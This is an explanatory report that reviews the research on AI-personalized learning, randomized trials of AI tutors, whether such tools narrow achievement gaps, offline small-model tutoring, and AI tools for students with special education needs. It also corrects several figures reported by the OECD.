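### What does "personalized" mean?

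Companies and researchers use "personalized" for several kinds of adaptation, and the evidence for them differs.

The evidence is strongest for adapting **difficulty and pace**. In chapter 4 of the Outlook, Sebastian Strauß and Nikol Rummel of Ruhr University Bochum discuss the "expertise reversal effect", in which very detailed support can lower the performance of people who are already competent, while beginners struggle with too little. Vincent-Lancrin cites a randomized trial in Maine in which students learned more with adaptive mathematics homework software, especially those who started with lower results. The software also gave immediate feedback and sent reports to teachers, who received training, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of tasks alone.

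Generative AI most easily changes **the form of explanation**, but tailoring an explanation to a student's error may help less than one would expect. In November 2026, Asher and colleagues reported an experiment in which 400 American adults learned to turn word problems about fences into equations. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer and another also saw a standard explanation. A third group got the standard explanation plus two or three sentences about their own mistake, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers found no evidence that the personal explanation was better than the standard one, and neither was reliably better than just seeing the answer.

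A fourth group had to talk with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. These students resolved 64% of their errors in the dialogue. On later test questions similar to the practice tasks, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups given explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The tutoring took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may reflect extra practice, and a session with three practice problems is weak evidence about effects over a school year. Still, the result suggests that adapting to a student's error works better when the student has to correct it than when the software explains it.

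The experiment did not test changing the language level of problems. A student who can't follow the wording of a problem can't show what they know about the mathematics.

A chatbot can adapt a problem to **students' interests** in seconds, for example by turning a problem about fencing into one about a football field. Li and Hu suggest that AI tutors could draw on sports, music or popular culture to keep students motivated, but they cite no trial of this. A familiar setting may encourage a student to try harder, but it does not make the mathematics easier, and a careless rewrite can change the problem or add distracting details.

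"Learning styles" should not guide personalization either. According to the theory, some people learn best by seeing, others by listening or by handling things, so teaching should match each student's style. Students have preferences, but experiments have not produced good evidence that they learn more when the format matches their supposed style. The idea persists in writing about educational technology. Vincent-Lancrin listed adapting to learning styles among the benefits of digital tools in 2023, and Hu and colleagues did the same for generative AI in 2025. Reading a text aloud to a student with dyslexia is different because it removes a specific obstacle to understanding.

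## Do AI tutors improve learning, and do they narrow achievement gaps?

AI tutors have raised students' scores in several randomized trials, at least when the tutors were designed or instructed to teach. On tests taken soon after the lessons, the gains range from about a quarter to almost two-thirds of a standard deviation. There is much less evidence that these gains last. There is also little evidence on whether AI tutors narrow achievement gaps, which also depends on who uses them and how good each group's tools are.

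### An AI tutor against a Harvard physics class

The Outlook's most striking tutoring result comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard University. In fall 2023 Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics there, compared an AI tutor with the course's usual classes. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the study had 194 students in two groups. In the first week, one group learned together in class under an instructor's guidance, while the other studied a parallel lesson at home with the tutor. The groups swapped the following week. Because every student tried both methods, differences in ability between the groups should largely cancel out.

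Students took a test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 points after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They gained about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class, which implies that they started at about 2.8. The OECD gives the effect size as 0.63 and calls it large. Students also needed less time with the AI tutor than in class, and felt more engaged and motivated.

The OECD gives the sample as 316, but the trial had 194 students. The higher figure probably counts test scores, since 194 students taking two lessons each could produce up to 388, and some will have missed a lesson or a test. The discrepancy does not change the trial's result.

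Kestin built the tutor on a GPT model, but unlike an ordinary chatbot, it had detailed instructions for every lesson, which the team wrote to keep the content accurate and well structured. Kestin and Miller believe that students benefited from personal feedback and from working at their own pace. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed, and a good interactive lesson without AI would also let students set their own pace at home. The trial covered only two lessons, and all the students attended one of the world's most selective universities. The result shows that a carefully prepared AI lesson can beat good teaching in the short run, but it is weak evidence that such a lesson would help a 13-year-old who struggles with fractions.

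### Tutor CoPilot, an assistant for human tutors

Tutor CoPilot advises human tutors and does not message students directly. The tutor teaches mathematics by online chat and can click a button when a student makes a mistake. The software removes names and sends the latest part of the conversation to a language model, along with guidance based on how experienced teachers reason about such mistakes. It then displays three possible replies. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

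*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the tool for seven weeks in spring 2024 with a tutoring company and a school district in the southern United States. The students were in grades 3 to 6 and had performed below grade level on the state test. Two-thirds came from economically disadvantaged families. The researchers randomly assigned tutors, not students, to work with or without the tool.

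The OECD reports 1,800 students and 900 tutors, which is the number of tutors the researchers first assigned to groups. Their current analysis covers 1,013 students and the 783 tutors who went on to teach in the trial, so the OECD probably took its student figure from an earlier version of the paper.

At the end of a session, students can take an "exit ticket," a short test that they must pass before moving on to the next lesson. Students passed it in 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't have the tool and 66% of sessions with tutors who did. Many tutors who had the tool didn't use it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in only about three sessions in ten.

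The OECD also swaps two of the results. The Outlook reports the largest gain, 9 percentage points, for students of the least experienced tutors, and a gain of 7 points for those of tutors with low quality ratings. Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with the pass rate rising from 56% to 65% for students of the lowest-rated tutors and from 61% to 68% for those of the least experienced. The main message still holds, because the tool helped most where the tutoring was weakest. Students of low-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as students of high-rated tutors without it.

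A difference in how the tutors taught may explain this result. Across more than 350,000 chat messages, tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often, while tutors without it gave more generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" In interviews, tutors said they liked the tool's explanations but had to simplify some that were too advanced for the children.

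### Trials in secondary schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that compared AI tutoring directly with human tutoring among 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave some of them a written hint and connected others to a tutoring chat. The trial randomly assigned those in the chat to either a human tutor who wrote the messages or LearnLM, which drafted them for a human tutor to check.

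| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one right answer after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right answer to the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most demanding test because the student faces new material without help. LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors on this test, but the 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true difference, runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. LearnLM may therefore have had no advantage over the tutors. Its 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

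The trial does not show how LearnLM would have done alone. The tutors sent about three-quarters of its 3,617 drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged, and a later review of their edits found only five factual errors and nothing harmful. They most often intervened to change the pace, because the model kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. One tutor recalled students who "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the problem. Without supervision, some of the students who most needed help might have given up.

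*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger English trial of Medly, a tutor that works with students directly. Students use it to practice written answers to science questions for the GCSE, the exams that English students take at about 16. The software looks for weak areas, adjusts the difficulty and marks answers by the exam boards' criteria. Students in Years 9 and 10 did one activity of about 30 minutes a week for four weeks. The comparison group revised the same topic for the same time with any other materials they liked, and some used established digital platforms such as Sparx Science. The trial therefore compared Medly with ordinary revision, which is a fairer test than comparing it with no revision.

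After adjustment for earlier scores, the Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 points on the final test and the comparison group averaged 11.39. The effect size was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). The estimates were positive in physics, chemistry and biology. Both groups averaged less than 40% of the available points.

The trial's main weakness is that 31% of the 929 students did not take the final test, and more students dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. The trial understates Medly's effect if the missing comparison students were mostly weak and overstates it if they were mostly strong. The test was also similar to what Medly has students practice. An AI marked the answers, although teachers checked the marks.

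The OECD also draws on a trial in nine secondary schools in Nigeria, where students used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, in an after-school program. They worked in pairs, and teachers showed them how to use it and supplied prompts. The OECD describes the effect on learning as positive and medium-sized, but unless the comparison students also had after-school lessons, part of the gain may come from extra teaching time. The result is important because teachers, rather than the software, provided the teaching method. Such guidance seems to matter, since students in the trial in Türkiye who practiced with a standard chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never used it.

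### Do the gains last?

Most of these tests came within days or weeks of the lessons. Wang and colleagues had registered the year-end mathematics test as the main outcome for Tutor CoPilot. They switched to exit tickets because students kept moving between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't, so few students had much more exposure to it than others.

The researchers found no significant gain on the year-end test. They roughly project that a full year of tutoring with the tool might raise results by 0.024 standard deviations. The tool costs only about $20 per tutor a year, so even a gain that small could be worth the money, but it would hardly change an achievement gap. On its web page for the Outlook, the OECD cites "robust research evidence" that such tools help inexperienced tutors improve student learning. That description is reasonable for exit tickets but too strong for learning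 over a school year.

*Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* reports a trial with 386 students in an eight-week animal physiology laboratory course at Foshan University in China. AI support raised the average final exam score to 94.3, compared with 89.1 under traditional teaching. In the students' next course, the averages were 85.9 and 84.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that the benefit lasted.

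Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, add little on this point so far. The OECD cites one from 2025 by Kaliisa and colleagues, in which students learned about as much from AI feedback as from human feedback. That analysis covers all forms of AI, including systems much older than chatbots. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools trials of training in simulated surgery and finds no difference between AI and expert teachers on one measure of skill. The AI groups scored slightly higher on overall performance, but one flawed study supplied about 80% of the weight in that result. They also reported more distraction. Results from surgical training are also a poor guide to mathematics lessons for children.

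Harrison and colleagues point out that by the time researchers publish a long trial, developers may have changed the model, the interface and the feedback, leaving a result that applies only to a product schools can no longer get. They propose many short randomized trials, repeated with new versions and new schools, and they treat their own result as a first signal. They also argue that the teaching approach, such as having students find and correct their errors, changes more slowly than the software. If so, a trial of an older tool can still help schools judge a newer one that uses the same approach. But short trials can't measure effects over several years, and large achievement gaps take years to develop.

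### The essay programs in Brazil

The Outlook's executive summary cites "a large-scale experiment in rural Brazil" as evidence that AI can help students in places with little equipment. Seiji Isotani, a computer scientist who worked on the program, gives the details in an interview. After the pandemic, the Brazilian government wanted to improve the writing of students in grades 5 to 9. Students wrote essays on paper, and a teacher photographed them with a phone. Most schools had an internet connection at least in the principal's office, so the teacher left the phone there when convenient, often at lunchtime. An app uploaded the photographs to a server, which analyzed the essays and sent back an overview of each student and class, with suggestions for teaching.

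The program is ingenious, but the executive summary describes it misleadingly. Isotani and his colleagues did not use generative AI. They have since tried it and found it worse at this task, because it tends to correct spelling mistakes while reading the photograph, and the teacher needs to see them. The program also was not mainly rural. In slides for a conference talk, Isotani (2024) summarizes the program's use in about 102,000 entries, 79% of them urban and 21% rural.

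Isotani told the OECD that the program reached about half a million students in 1,500 municipalities and that an analysis over a year found benefits. He mentions no comparison group or effect size in the interview. His account is good evidence that such a system can work across a large, unequal country, but it does not show how much more the students learned.

Researchers ran a randomized trial of a different Brazilian program, Letrus, in the state of Espírito Santo. The software scores and comments on high school students' practice essays for the national university entrance exam. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials of social programs, summarizes the findings in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*. Teachers in schools with the software gave students individual feedback more often, and essay scores rose.

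J-PAL presents the software as a possible way to narrow the gap between public and private schools, since public school students tend to score lower on the essay and their teachers have little time for individual help. The gap will shrink if public schools get the software and private schools have nothing comparable, but private schools can buy essay software too.

### When does a gain narrow a gap?

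A positive average effect does not narrow a gap. If all students gain the same amount, they all move up together and the gap stays as it was. The change depends on how many students in each group use the tool and how much those users gain:

New gap = old gap + (share of advantaged students who use the tool × their gain) − (share of disadvantaged students who use it × their gain)

Suppose advantaged students score 0.80 standard deviations higher than disadvantaged students, and a tool adds 0.20 for everyone who uses it. If 20% of disadvantaged students and 50% of advantaged students use it, disadvantaged students gain 0.04 on average, advantaged students gain 0.10, and the gap grows to 0.86. If 80% of disadvantaged students use it and advantaged students' use stays at 50%, disadvantaged students gain 0.16 on average and the gap shrinks to 0.74.

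The table adds cases where the gain varies among students or the tool does harm. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Disadvantaged students | Advantaged students | New gap (old gap: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% use it and gain 0.20 | 50% use it and gain 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 80% use it and gain 0.20 | 50% use it and gain 0.20 | 0.74 |
| All use it and gain 0.20 | All use it and gain 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 80% use it and gain 0.10 | 50% use it and gain 0.20 | 0.82 |
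| All use it and gain 0.20 | None use it | 0.60 |
| 20% use it and lose 0.10 | 50% use it and lose 0.10 | 0.77 |

In the fourth row, far more disadvantaged than advantaged students use AI, but the gap still grows because their tool is only half as good. A government that counts only how many students have access would miss this. The fifth row is the best case for narrowing the gap with this tool, and even there the gap shrinks by only a quarter. In the last row, the gap shrinks because the tool is harmful and advantaged students use it more, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

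The formula leaves out indirect effects. A teacher who saves time on marking, for example, might spend it with the students who are furthest behind, including some who never use the tool.

### Which students gain most?

The English trial of Medly is one of the few with separate results by family income. Harrison and colleagues counted students as disadvantaged if they were eligible for free school meals. The effect size was 0.28 for disadvantaged students and 0.35 for the others. If these estimates are right, the gap would widen by 0.07 standard deviations if everyone used Medly. However, the interval for disadvantaged students runs from −0.04 to 0.59, so the data are also consistent with a much larger benefit for them than for the others. Harrison and colleagues rightly conclude that there is no clear evidence of a difference, but their trial was too small to show that the effects were equal.

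Evidence on prior achievement is a little more encouraging, but most of it is indirect. In the Maine trial described earlier, weaker students gained most, but the software did not use generative AI. The students in the Tutor CoPilot trial were all behind in mathematics, so their progress could help close a gap with students outside the program. In the Harvard course, Miller thought the tutor's main advantage was that it could support students with little background in physics without boring those who had more. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but confirming it would require separate figures for the two groups.

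Other findings suggest that students who already have advantages may get more out of AI. In an Indonesian study that the OECD cites, students who used ChatGPT to prepare speeches in English learned more about argumentation than students who used a search engine, but the results depended on how well they wrote prompts and how good their English was. In the Medly group, each additional question a student answered was associated with about 0.18 more points on the final test. The extra practice may have raised scores, but more motivated students may also have answered more questions and would have done better anyway. Some teachers in that trial also noticed that some students worked through the reasoning while others just wanted the answer.

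These differences matter most when use is voluntary. If a school only gives students logins, those who readily seek help will probably use the tutor most. When a whole class uses the tutor during a lesson, the shares in the formula become more similar, though students can still differ in how much they learn. In the Medly trial, four of the six teachers who described their practice used the tutor in lessons, and two set it as homework.

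### The case for narrower gaps and the case for wider ones

The best argument that AI could narrow gaps is that it helps students more when they would otherwise have no tutor. Families with money can hire a private tutor when a child falls behind, but poorer families usually can't. In the LearnLM trial, supervised AI raised the rate of right answers on a second try by almost 28 percentage points compared with a written hint, but by less than 2 points compared with a human tutor.

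Isotani adds in the OECD interview that a wealthy family may also pay for a psychologist and a career adviser. He imagines a poor student having three specialized AI programs on a phone, for learning, well-being and career choices, that would work with the student's family or other caregivers. He gives no results for this proposal.

The argument that AI widens achievement gaps is based on current patterns of use. High-income countries accounted for 60% of generative AI use in 2025, up from 55% in 2024, according to World Bank research that the OECD cites. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. Their true share may be a little higher because the figures don't count people who run models offline. The OECD interprets the figures as a sign of a widening digital divide.

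AI use also varies within countries. Younger and more educated people generated much of the traffic to AI tools in 2024. In the Swiss survey, weekly use was more common in general upper secondary schools than in vocational education. If students from richer families are more likely to attend general schools, their greater use would tend to widen the achievement gap when the tool helps learning and narrow it when the tool harms learning. Surveys of use alone can't show which is happening.

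Free chatbots remove the price barrier, but students still need a device and an internet connection. Correia notes in *AI in Education* that a third of humanity is offline, and that access to the most advanced systems depends on subscriptions and on language. A family that pays for a better model may get more accurate explanations, but none of the trials described here compares free and paid versions, so the size of this advantage is unknown. Access problems also occur in wealthy countries. In England, the clearest practical difficulties with Medly were logging in and using it on mobile devices.

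Some governments have begun to provide AI tools. Korea has licensed AI tutors for its schools, and Estonia's AI Leap program aims to give upper secondary students free access to chatbots set up for learning. Such programs make access more equal, which rules out the worst cases in the table, but they narrow achievement gaps only if disadvantaged students use the tools more than others or gain more from them.

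The stronger argument at present is that AI will widen achievement gaps where families and students must arrange it themselves. The argument that AI will narrow gaps is sound, but it depends on schools providing a good tutor to students who have no other help.

### Can offline tools reach the students who are left out?

The OECD recommends that governments provide devices and connections for all students, and other solutions where divides persist. Of these other solutions, it describes "AI in education unplugged," the approach behind the Brazilian essay program, in the most detail. Isotani, Bittencourt and colleagues (2023) developed the approach in *AIED Unplugged* in response to policymakers in poorer countries who feared that AI would leave their students further behind.

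The approach uses equipment that people already have. Isotani told the OECD that about 90% of the world's population had access to a mobile phone in 2022, but that only 15% of people in low-income communities had a stable internet connection. On current trends, he thinks these communities might need about a century to catch up. His systems therefore require only a simple phone and a connection about once a week. Most of the students have no device, so a teacher, parent or mentor usually operates the phone and can catch biased or unsuitable advice before it reaches the child.

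The newer idea is to run a small language model on the phone, without an internet connection. *Win-win situation* proposes a low-cost system of this kind for schools without internet access. Isotani sees particular promise in small models that do one narrow task, such as giving short feedback on a misunderstanding about decimals or helping a teacher plan a lesson. Users could also speak to the model, which would help people who are not used to typing or to apps.

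Current small models have serious weaknesses as tutors. According to Isotani, they make up facts more often than large models, sometimes invent words, and give some incomprehensible answers. In a January 2025 test, answering a spoken question took more than a minute. He expects newer models to be faster and better, and progress since then has probably reduced some of these problems.

When Isotani's team asked models to teach by the Socratic method, the large online models asked questions without giving the answer, but the small offline models almost always gave it. Most of the favorable trials used tutors or teaching plans designed to make students do the thinking, and a tool that gives students the answers can leave them worse off. If poor students have an offline chatbot and rich students have a good online tutor, the achievement gap could widen even though both groups have access to AI.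 Until small models can teach reliably, the better-tested option for schools with poor connections is the older system, where a server analyzes students' work and a teacher decides what to do with the results.

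## How do AI tools for students with special education needs work?

The AI tutors described so far are designed for students who can read the question, follow the explanation and type an answer. For students with special education needs, one of these steps may be the main obstacle. Much of the software made for them therefore does something other than tutoring.

Emma Linsenmayer reviewed these tools for the OECD in September 2025, in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs*. She sorts the needs into three groups: learning disabilities, physical impairments and mental disorders. Learning disabilities include dyslexia, dysgraphia and dyscalculia, which affect reading, writing and arithmetic. Physical impairments affect hearing, vision, speech or movement. Mental disorders include autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though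 the label "mental disorders" is debatable. Linsenmayer herself describes ADHD as a neurodevelopmental disorder. The OECD's *AI to Support Neurodivergent Learners in Vocational Education and Training*, which Marguerita Lane prepared from more than 50 interviews, treats autism, ADHD and dyslexia together as forms of neurodivergence.

Linsenmayer included only tools that were supported by some research or had concrete plans for it, and left out those that present disabled students as needing to be "fixed." Her examples are therefore probably better than the average product.

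Sorting AI tools by what they do is more useful than sorting them by diagnosis, because tools for students with different diagnoses can work the same way. Speech recognition, for example, can type an essay for a student with dyslexia, caption a lesson for a deaf student or check how well a child reads aloud.

| Job | Typical input | What the software produces |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a difficulty | Handwriting, recorded speech or answers in a game | A score, or a warning that a specialist should follow up |
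| Training a weak skill | The student's answers, movements or reading aloud | The next task, a hint or a correction |
| Giving access to ordinary lessons | Text, speech, images or video | The same content in another form |
| Helping adults prepare | Lesson texts, student profiles or recordings of sessions | Worksheets, plans, reports or advice |

### Detecting a difficulty

Dynamilis, an app from the Swiss company School Rebound, assesses the handwriting of children aged 5 to 12, who write on a tablet with a stylus. In the standard paper test, the BHK, a child copies a text for five minutes and an expert then scores the page, which can take 15 minutes. The expert sees only the finished writing, while a tablet also records how the child produced it. According to *Tools and Methods for Diagnosing Developmental Dysgraphia in the Digital Age*, the tablet stores the pen's position, pressure and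 angle every 5 or 10 milliseconds, so a five-minute test produces 30,000 to 60,000 readings.

Asselborn, Gargot and colleagues (2018) published the research behind the app in *Automated human-level diagnosis of dysgraphia using a consumer tablet*. They had 298 children, 56 of them with dysgraphia, take the BHK test on a sheet of paper laid over a tablet. From each recording they calculated 53 numerical features describing the shape of the writing and the pen's movement, pressure and tilt.

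The most informative feature is how smoothly the pen speeds up and slows down. Children with dysgraphia tend to move the pen more jerkily than fluent writers do. The researchers measured this with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into slow and fast oscillations. Jerky writing contains more of the fast ones. Of the eight most useful features, only the space between words is visible on the finished page.

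A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, then classifies the child. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the pressure changes faster than a certain rate, and the child gets the classification that most trees reach. In the researchers' test, the model correctly classified 96.6% of the children with dysgraphia and 99.2% of those without it.

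Such a model learns whatever differences separate the two groups in its training data, which may include differences other than the disorder. In *Methodological issues in the creation of a diagnosis tool for dysgraphia* (2019), Deschamps, Gaffet and colleagues pointed out that the two groups had written on different tablets, a serious concern for a method that uses pen pressure. In their *Reply* (2019), Asselborn, Gargot and colleagues explained how they had calibrated the tablets. They also acknowledged that they had recruited the children with dysgraphia through specialist centers, so the model may recognize severe cases better than mild ones.

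A yes-or-no answer is also of limited use to a teacher. *Extending the Spectrum of Dysgraphia* (Asselborn, Chapatte and Dillenbourg, 2020) replaced it with a scale that shows how far a child is from the average for their age and gender. The Dynamilis app gives separate scores for precision, speed, pressure and dexterity, and uses them to recommend some of its twelve games for training handwriting. In one game, the child steers a monkey in a balloon basket along a path of letter-like shapes and loses balloons for straying outside the line.

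Tools for speech and language work in a similar way but start from sound. The National AI Institute for Exceptional Education, a research group led by the University at Buffalo, is developing a set of them called AI Screener. *AI to screen for language and speech disorders among children* (Nealon, 2025) describes one, a sentence-recall test. A five-year-old hears sentences through headphones and repeats them word for word, which takes hearing, memory and a grasp of grammar. A specialist normally scores the answers, but the institute's program, AutoRSR, does this automatically. The researchers developed it with about 1,000 recordings of the test. Jinjun Xiong, who led the work, told Nealon that the program was roughly 90% as accurate as a human tester. Human testers also make mistakes, so this doesn't mean it is right 90% of the time.

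Other parts of the AI Screener need no formal test. The software can record a child talking in a classroom and compare the vocabulary, sentence structure and speech sounds with what is typical for the child's stage of development. The result helps parents decide whether to seek a full evaluation, but it is not a diagnosis.

According to Dinki (2026), in *AI institute shows NSF, IES how it’s building education tools*, an early model for InkSight, the institute's tool for finding signs of dyslexia and dysgraphia in handwriting, corrected children's spelling and grammar, erased faint writing and enhanced irrelevant marks on the page. It removed some of the errors it was supposed to find. The developers of the Brazilian essay program had the same problem with generative AI. Most software that reads handwriting or recognizes speech is useful because it guesses what a person meant, but a screening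 tool must preserve what the child actually wrote or said. The institute collected more than 2,000 handwriting samples from elementary school students and built recognition models for children's writing. In May 2026 it was planning to test its tools in local school districts over the following year, so the AI Screener is still a research project.

### Training a weak skill

Calcularis 2.0 is a set of computer games for children with dyscalculia. Many of these children have trouble understanding what numbers mean as well as calculating, so they use the games to practice moving between a quantity, a spoken number, a written number and a position on a number line. In one game, the child steers a cone to where a number such as 35 belongs on a line from 0 to 100, and has to land within 5% of it. Written numbers always show units in green, tens in blue and hundreds in red.

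Käser, Baschera and colleagues (2013), in *Design and evaluation of the computer-based training program Calcularis*, explain that the first version chose tasks using a network of 100 skills. An arrow from one skill to another meant that a child needed the first to learn the second. As in Bayesian knowledge tracing, the program kept an estimate of mastery for each skill, starting at 0.5, but it linked the skills, so an answer to 27 + 5 changed the estimates for that kind of addition and for easier and harder kinds.

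After each answer, the program makes one of three choices:

- If the estimate is above an upper limit, it moves on to a harder skill.
- If the estimate is below a lower limit, it goes back to a skill that the current one depends on.
- If the estimate is between the limits, it stays with the same skill.

Käser and colleagues set the limits so that a child passes a skill after about ten right answers in a row and fails it after about five wrong ones. In their pilot study, a child called Jane finished subtraction up to 100 in 71 tasks without going back. Another child, Anne, needed 241 because the program returned her several times to more basic skills.

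The program also has a library of typical errors. When a child makes the same error several times, the program selects a game that addresses the probable cause.

| Child's answer | Probable error | What the program trains next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 = 7 | Miscounting by one | Addition with colored blocks |
| 12 + 24 = 9 | Adding all the digits | The meaning of tens and units |
| 34 + 7 = 31 | Forgetting to carry | Crossing a ten, with colored blocks |
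| 24 − 3 = 12 | Writing 21 with its digits reversed | Turning spoken numbers into written ones |
| 34 − 17 = 23 | Taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column | The meaning of tens and units |

The program's current version has more than 250 skills and adds multiplication and division, according to *Efficacy of a Computer-Based Learning Program in Children With Developmental Dyscalculia* (Kohn, Rauscher and colleagues, 2020). The program doesn't require generative AI. Because its designers wrote the games and the list of errors themselves, it can't generate a false explanation.

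KOBI is an app for students with dyslexia that Slovenia introduced into general classrooms in 2024. It uses speech recognition to follow a student reading aloud, gives immediate feedback and adjusts to the student's pace. The speech recognition runs on the student's device, so the recordings do not have to go to a company's server.

Robots for autistic children offer both practice and company. Kiwi, a green, birdlike robot from the University of Southern California, sits on a table behind a tablet and plays a space explorer who needs the child's help to get home. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 who each had Kiwi at home for at least a month. The children played ten types of games, each with five levels of difficulty.

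Kiwi's software sets the level by reinforcement learning, a method that tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that earn the highest reward. The reward for each round equals the level, but it becomes negative if the child exceeds the limit of five mistakes, so a round at level 4 with too many mistakes earns −4. Over time the software should settle on the hardest level that the child can manage in each game. It uses a similar calculation to set how much help to give, from restating the goal to telling the child exactly how many objects are missing.

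The method needs many attempts, but a child who played every game once in each of 20 sessions would complete only 20 rounds per game. So the researchers first gave the software data from 31 preschool children who had used an earlier version.

Almost all of Kiwi's games cover early math, although Linsenmayer presents it as an aid to both math and social skills. In the main exception, the child names an alien's emotion from its face. QTrobot, made by the company LuxAI, is a better example of a tool for social practice. It uses a camera to follow the student's gestures and facial expressions, and can rehearse a conversation with a doctor or a receptionist. It can talk freely or keep to a fixed script when a therapy method requires one. Aida Nazari of LuxAI told the OECD that autistic students might find a robot so comfortable that they lose interest in talking to people. The company therefore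 designs its activities for the robot, the child and an adult together.

ECHOES, a British project, provides similar training with Andy, a character on a large touchscreen. Andy takes turns with the child in a magical garden and shows how to start or respond to an interaction. The developers wanted the software to work out the child's thoughts and feelings from eye movements and touch, but the children moved around the room and the data were unreliable. An adult now watches the child, enters observations and can choose the next activity or prompt Andy to act. The children also began to talk to the adult spontaneously, which is closer to the purpose of the training than talking to Andy.

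### Giving access to ordinary lessons

Access tools change how students receive material or give their answers, without changing the subject matter. The simplest is text-to-speech software, which reads text aloud, often highlighting each word, so that a student with dyslexia or poor sight can follow the same history textbook as the rest of the class.

Speech recognition does the reverse, turning speech into text. A model trained on recordings from many speakers matches the sound to likely words and uses context to choose among those that sound alike. It can produce live captions of a teacher's speech or take a student's dictation. Schools often introduced captions for deaf students and then found that they helped others, including students with ADHD who have trouble following a fast explanation. Similarly, Google made a feature for people with low vision that reads a highlighted word aloud,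 and language learners and people with dyslexia turned out to need it too.

Ordinary speech recognition works badly for people whose pronunciation differs greatly from that of the speakers in its training data. Voiceitt, an app for people with speech disabilities, solves this by learning how each user speaks. The user records words and phrases, and the app links the sounds to their meaning. It can then repeat a sentence in a clear computer voice, type it or add captions to a video call. The user has to make the recordings first and keep them up to date.

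Sign language is harder, because every national sign language has its own grammar and vocabulary. A European project, aiD, built a prototype that turns video of signing into text and typed text into video of a signing avatar. To train it, the researchers produced more than 28,000 videos of Greek Sign Language covering elementary school subjects. A school in another country would need a new set of videos in its own sign language.

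UNICEF is using generative AI to convert textbooks for students who can't see pictures or follow long paragraphs. The system takes a PDF and adds spoken descriptions of the images, simplified passages, subtitles and an option to have a topic explained as if to a five-year-old. Curriculum developers and people with disabilities check the results before students test the book. Students never deal with the AI directly, so unchecked descriptions don't reach the classroom. They choose which features to use, so a student who reads slowly but has no diagnosis can use the simplified version.

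### Helping teachers and therapists prepare

The second half of the Buffalo institute's work, the AI Orchestrator, is meant to help speech-language pathologists and teachers give each child individual support, according to the National AI Institute for Exceptional Education's *The Project*. One part stores evidence-based information about methods and materials, sorted by age, disability and area of need. Another uses data from earlier therapy sessions to recommend methods for a particular child. A third supplies new materials, such as flashcards with words and pictures for a child who has trouble with certain sounds.

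The institute also wants to automate paperwork. After a session with a group of children, a therapist has to remember what each one did and write it up. The planned software would record the session and draft the report, which the therapist could correct. This would help the children only indirectly, by giving the therapist more time and attention for the session.

Parents can also be the users. The institute's PaiCoach trains parents to give their autistic children better practice by analyzing videos of the parents reading to them. It scores the parent and comments on particular moments. In an example from the University at Buffalo's *Helping Kids Find Their Voice*, it might point out that the child stopped paying attention at the two-minute mark, and praise the mother for pausing to ask a question at the five-minute mark. Three families have recorded 473 such videos.

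Teachers without these products can use a general-purpose chatbot. Eleni Damianidou, head teacher of a lower secondary school in Cyprus, told the OECD that her staff have adapted exercises this way since April 2024. For autistic students, they ask the chatbot to replace abstract wording with concrete examples. She estimates that AI does 70% of the work, the class teacher does 10%, and she does the last 20%, drawing on her doctorate in special education. Most schools have nobody with that training to do the final check.

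### What has generative AI added since 2023?

The OECD's *Opportunities, guidelines and guardrails for effective and equitable use of AI* (2023), written with Education International, reflects expectations from when chatbots were new. It lists captions, speech-to-text and earlier detection of learning disabilities as AI's contributions to inclusion. It discusses generative AI separately, mostly as a help with lesson plans and critical thinking. By 2025, students with special needs were using chatbots as assistive technology.

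The largest change is that software can now rewrite content. Text-to-speech only reads a difficult sentence aloud, while a chatbot can shorten it, define a word in it or turn the page into questions. People interviewed for the vocational report told the OECD that some autistic students ask chatbots to explain metaphors, jokes and cultural references, and that many students with dyslexia use them to write quiz questions about a paragraph. Google's NotebookLM can turn notes into a podcast, which suits students who understand well but read slowly.

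For students with ADHD, AI tools often help with getting started. A teacher in an English survey cited by Linsenmayer said generative AI tools helped these students overcome "starting paralysis." A chatbot can suggest an outline or break an assignment into steps. Goblin Tools, a free website that doesn't require an account, makes to-do lists and estimates how long each task will take.

AI has also made image descriptions more flexible. A textbook's prepared description is the same for every student, but a blind student can ask a chatbot that accepts images a follow-up question, such as which of two lines on a graph is higher in 1950. The chatbot answers immediately, but no curriculum developer has checked the answer, and students who need image descriptions are the least able to notice errors in them.

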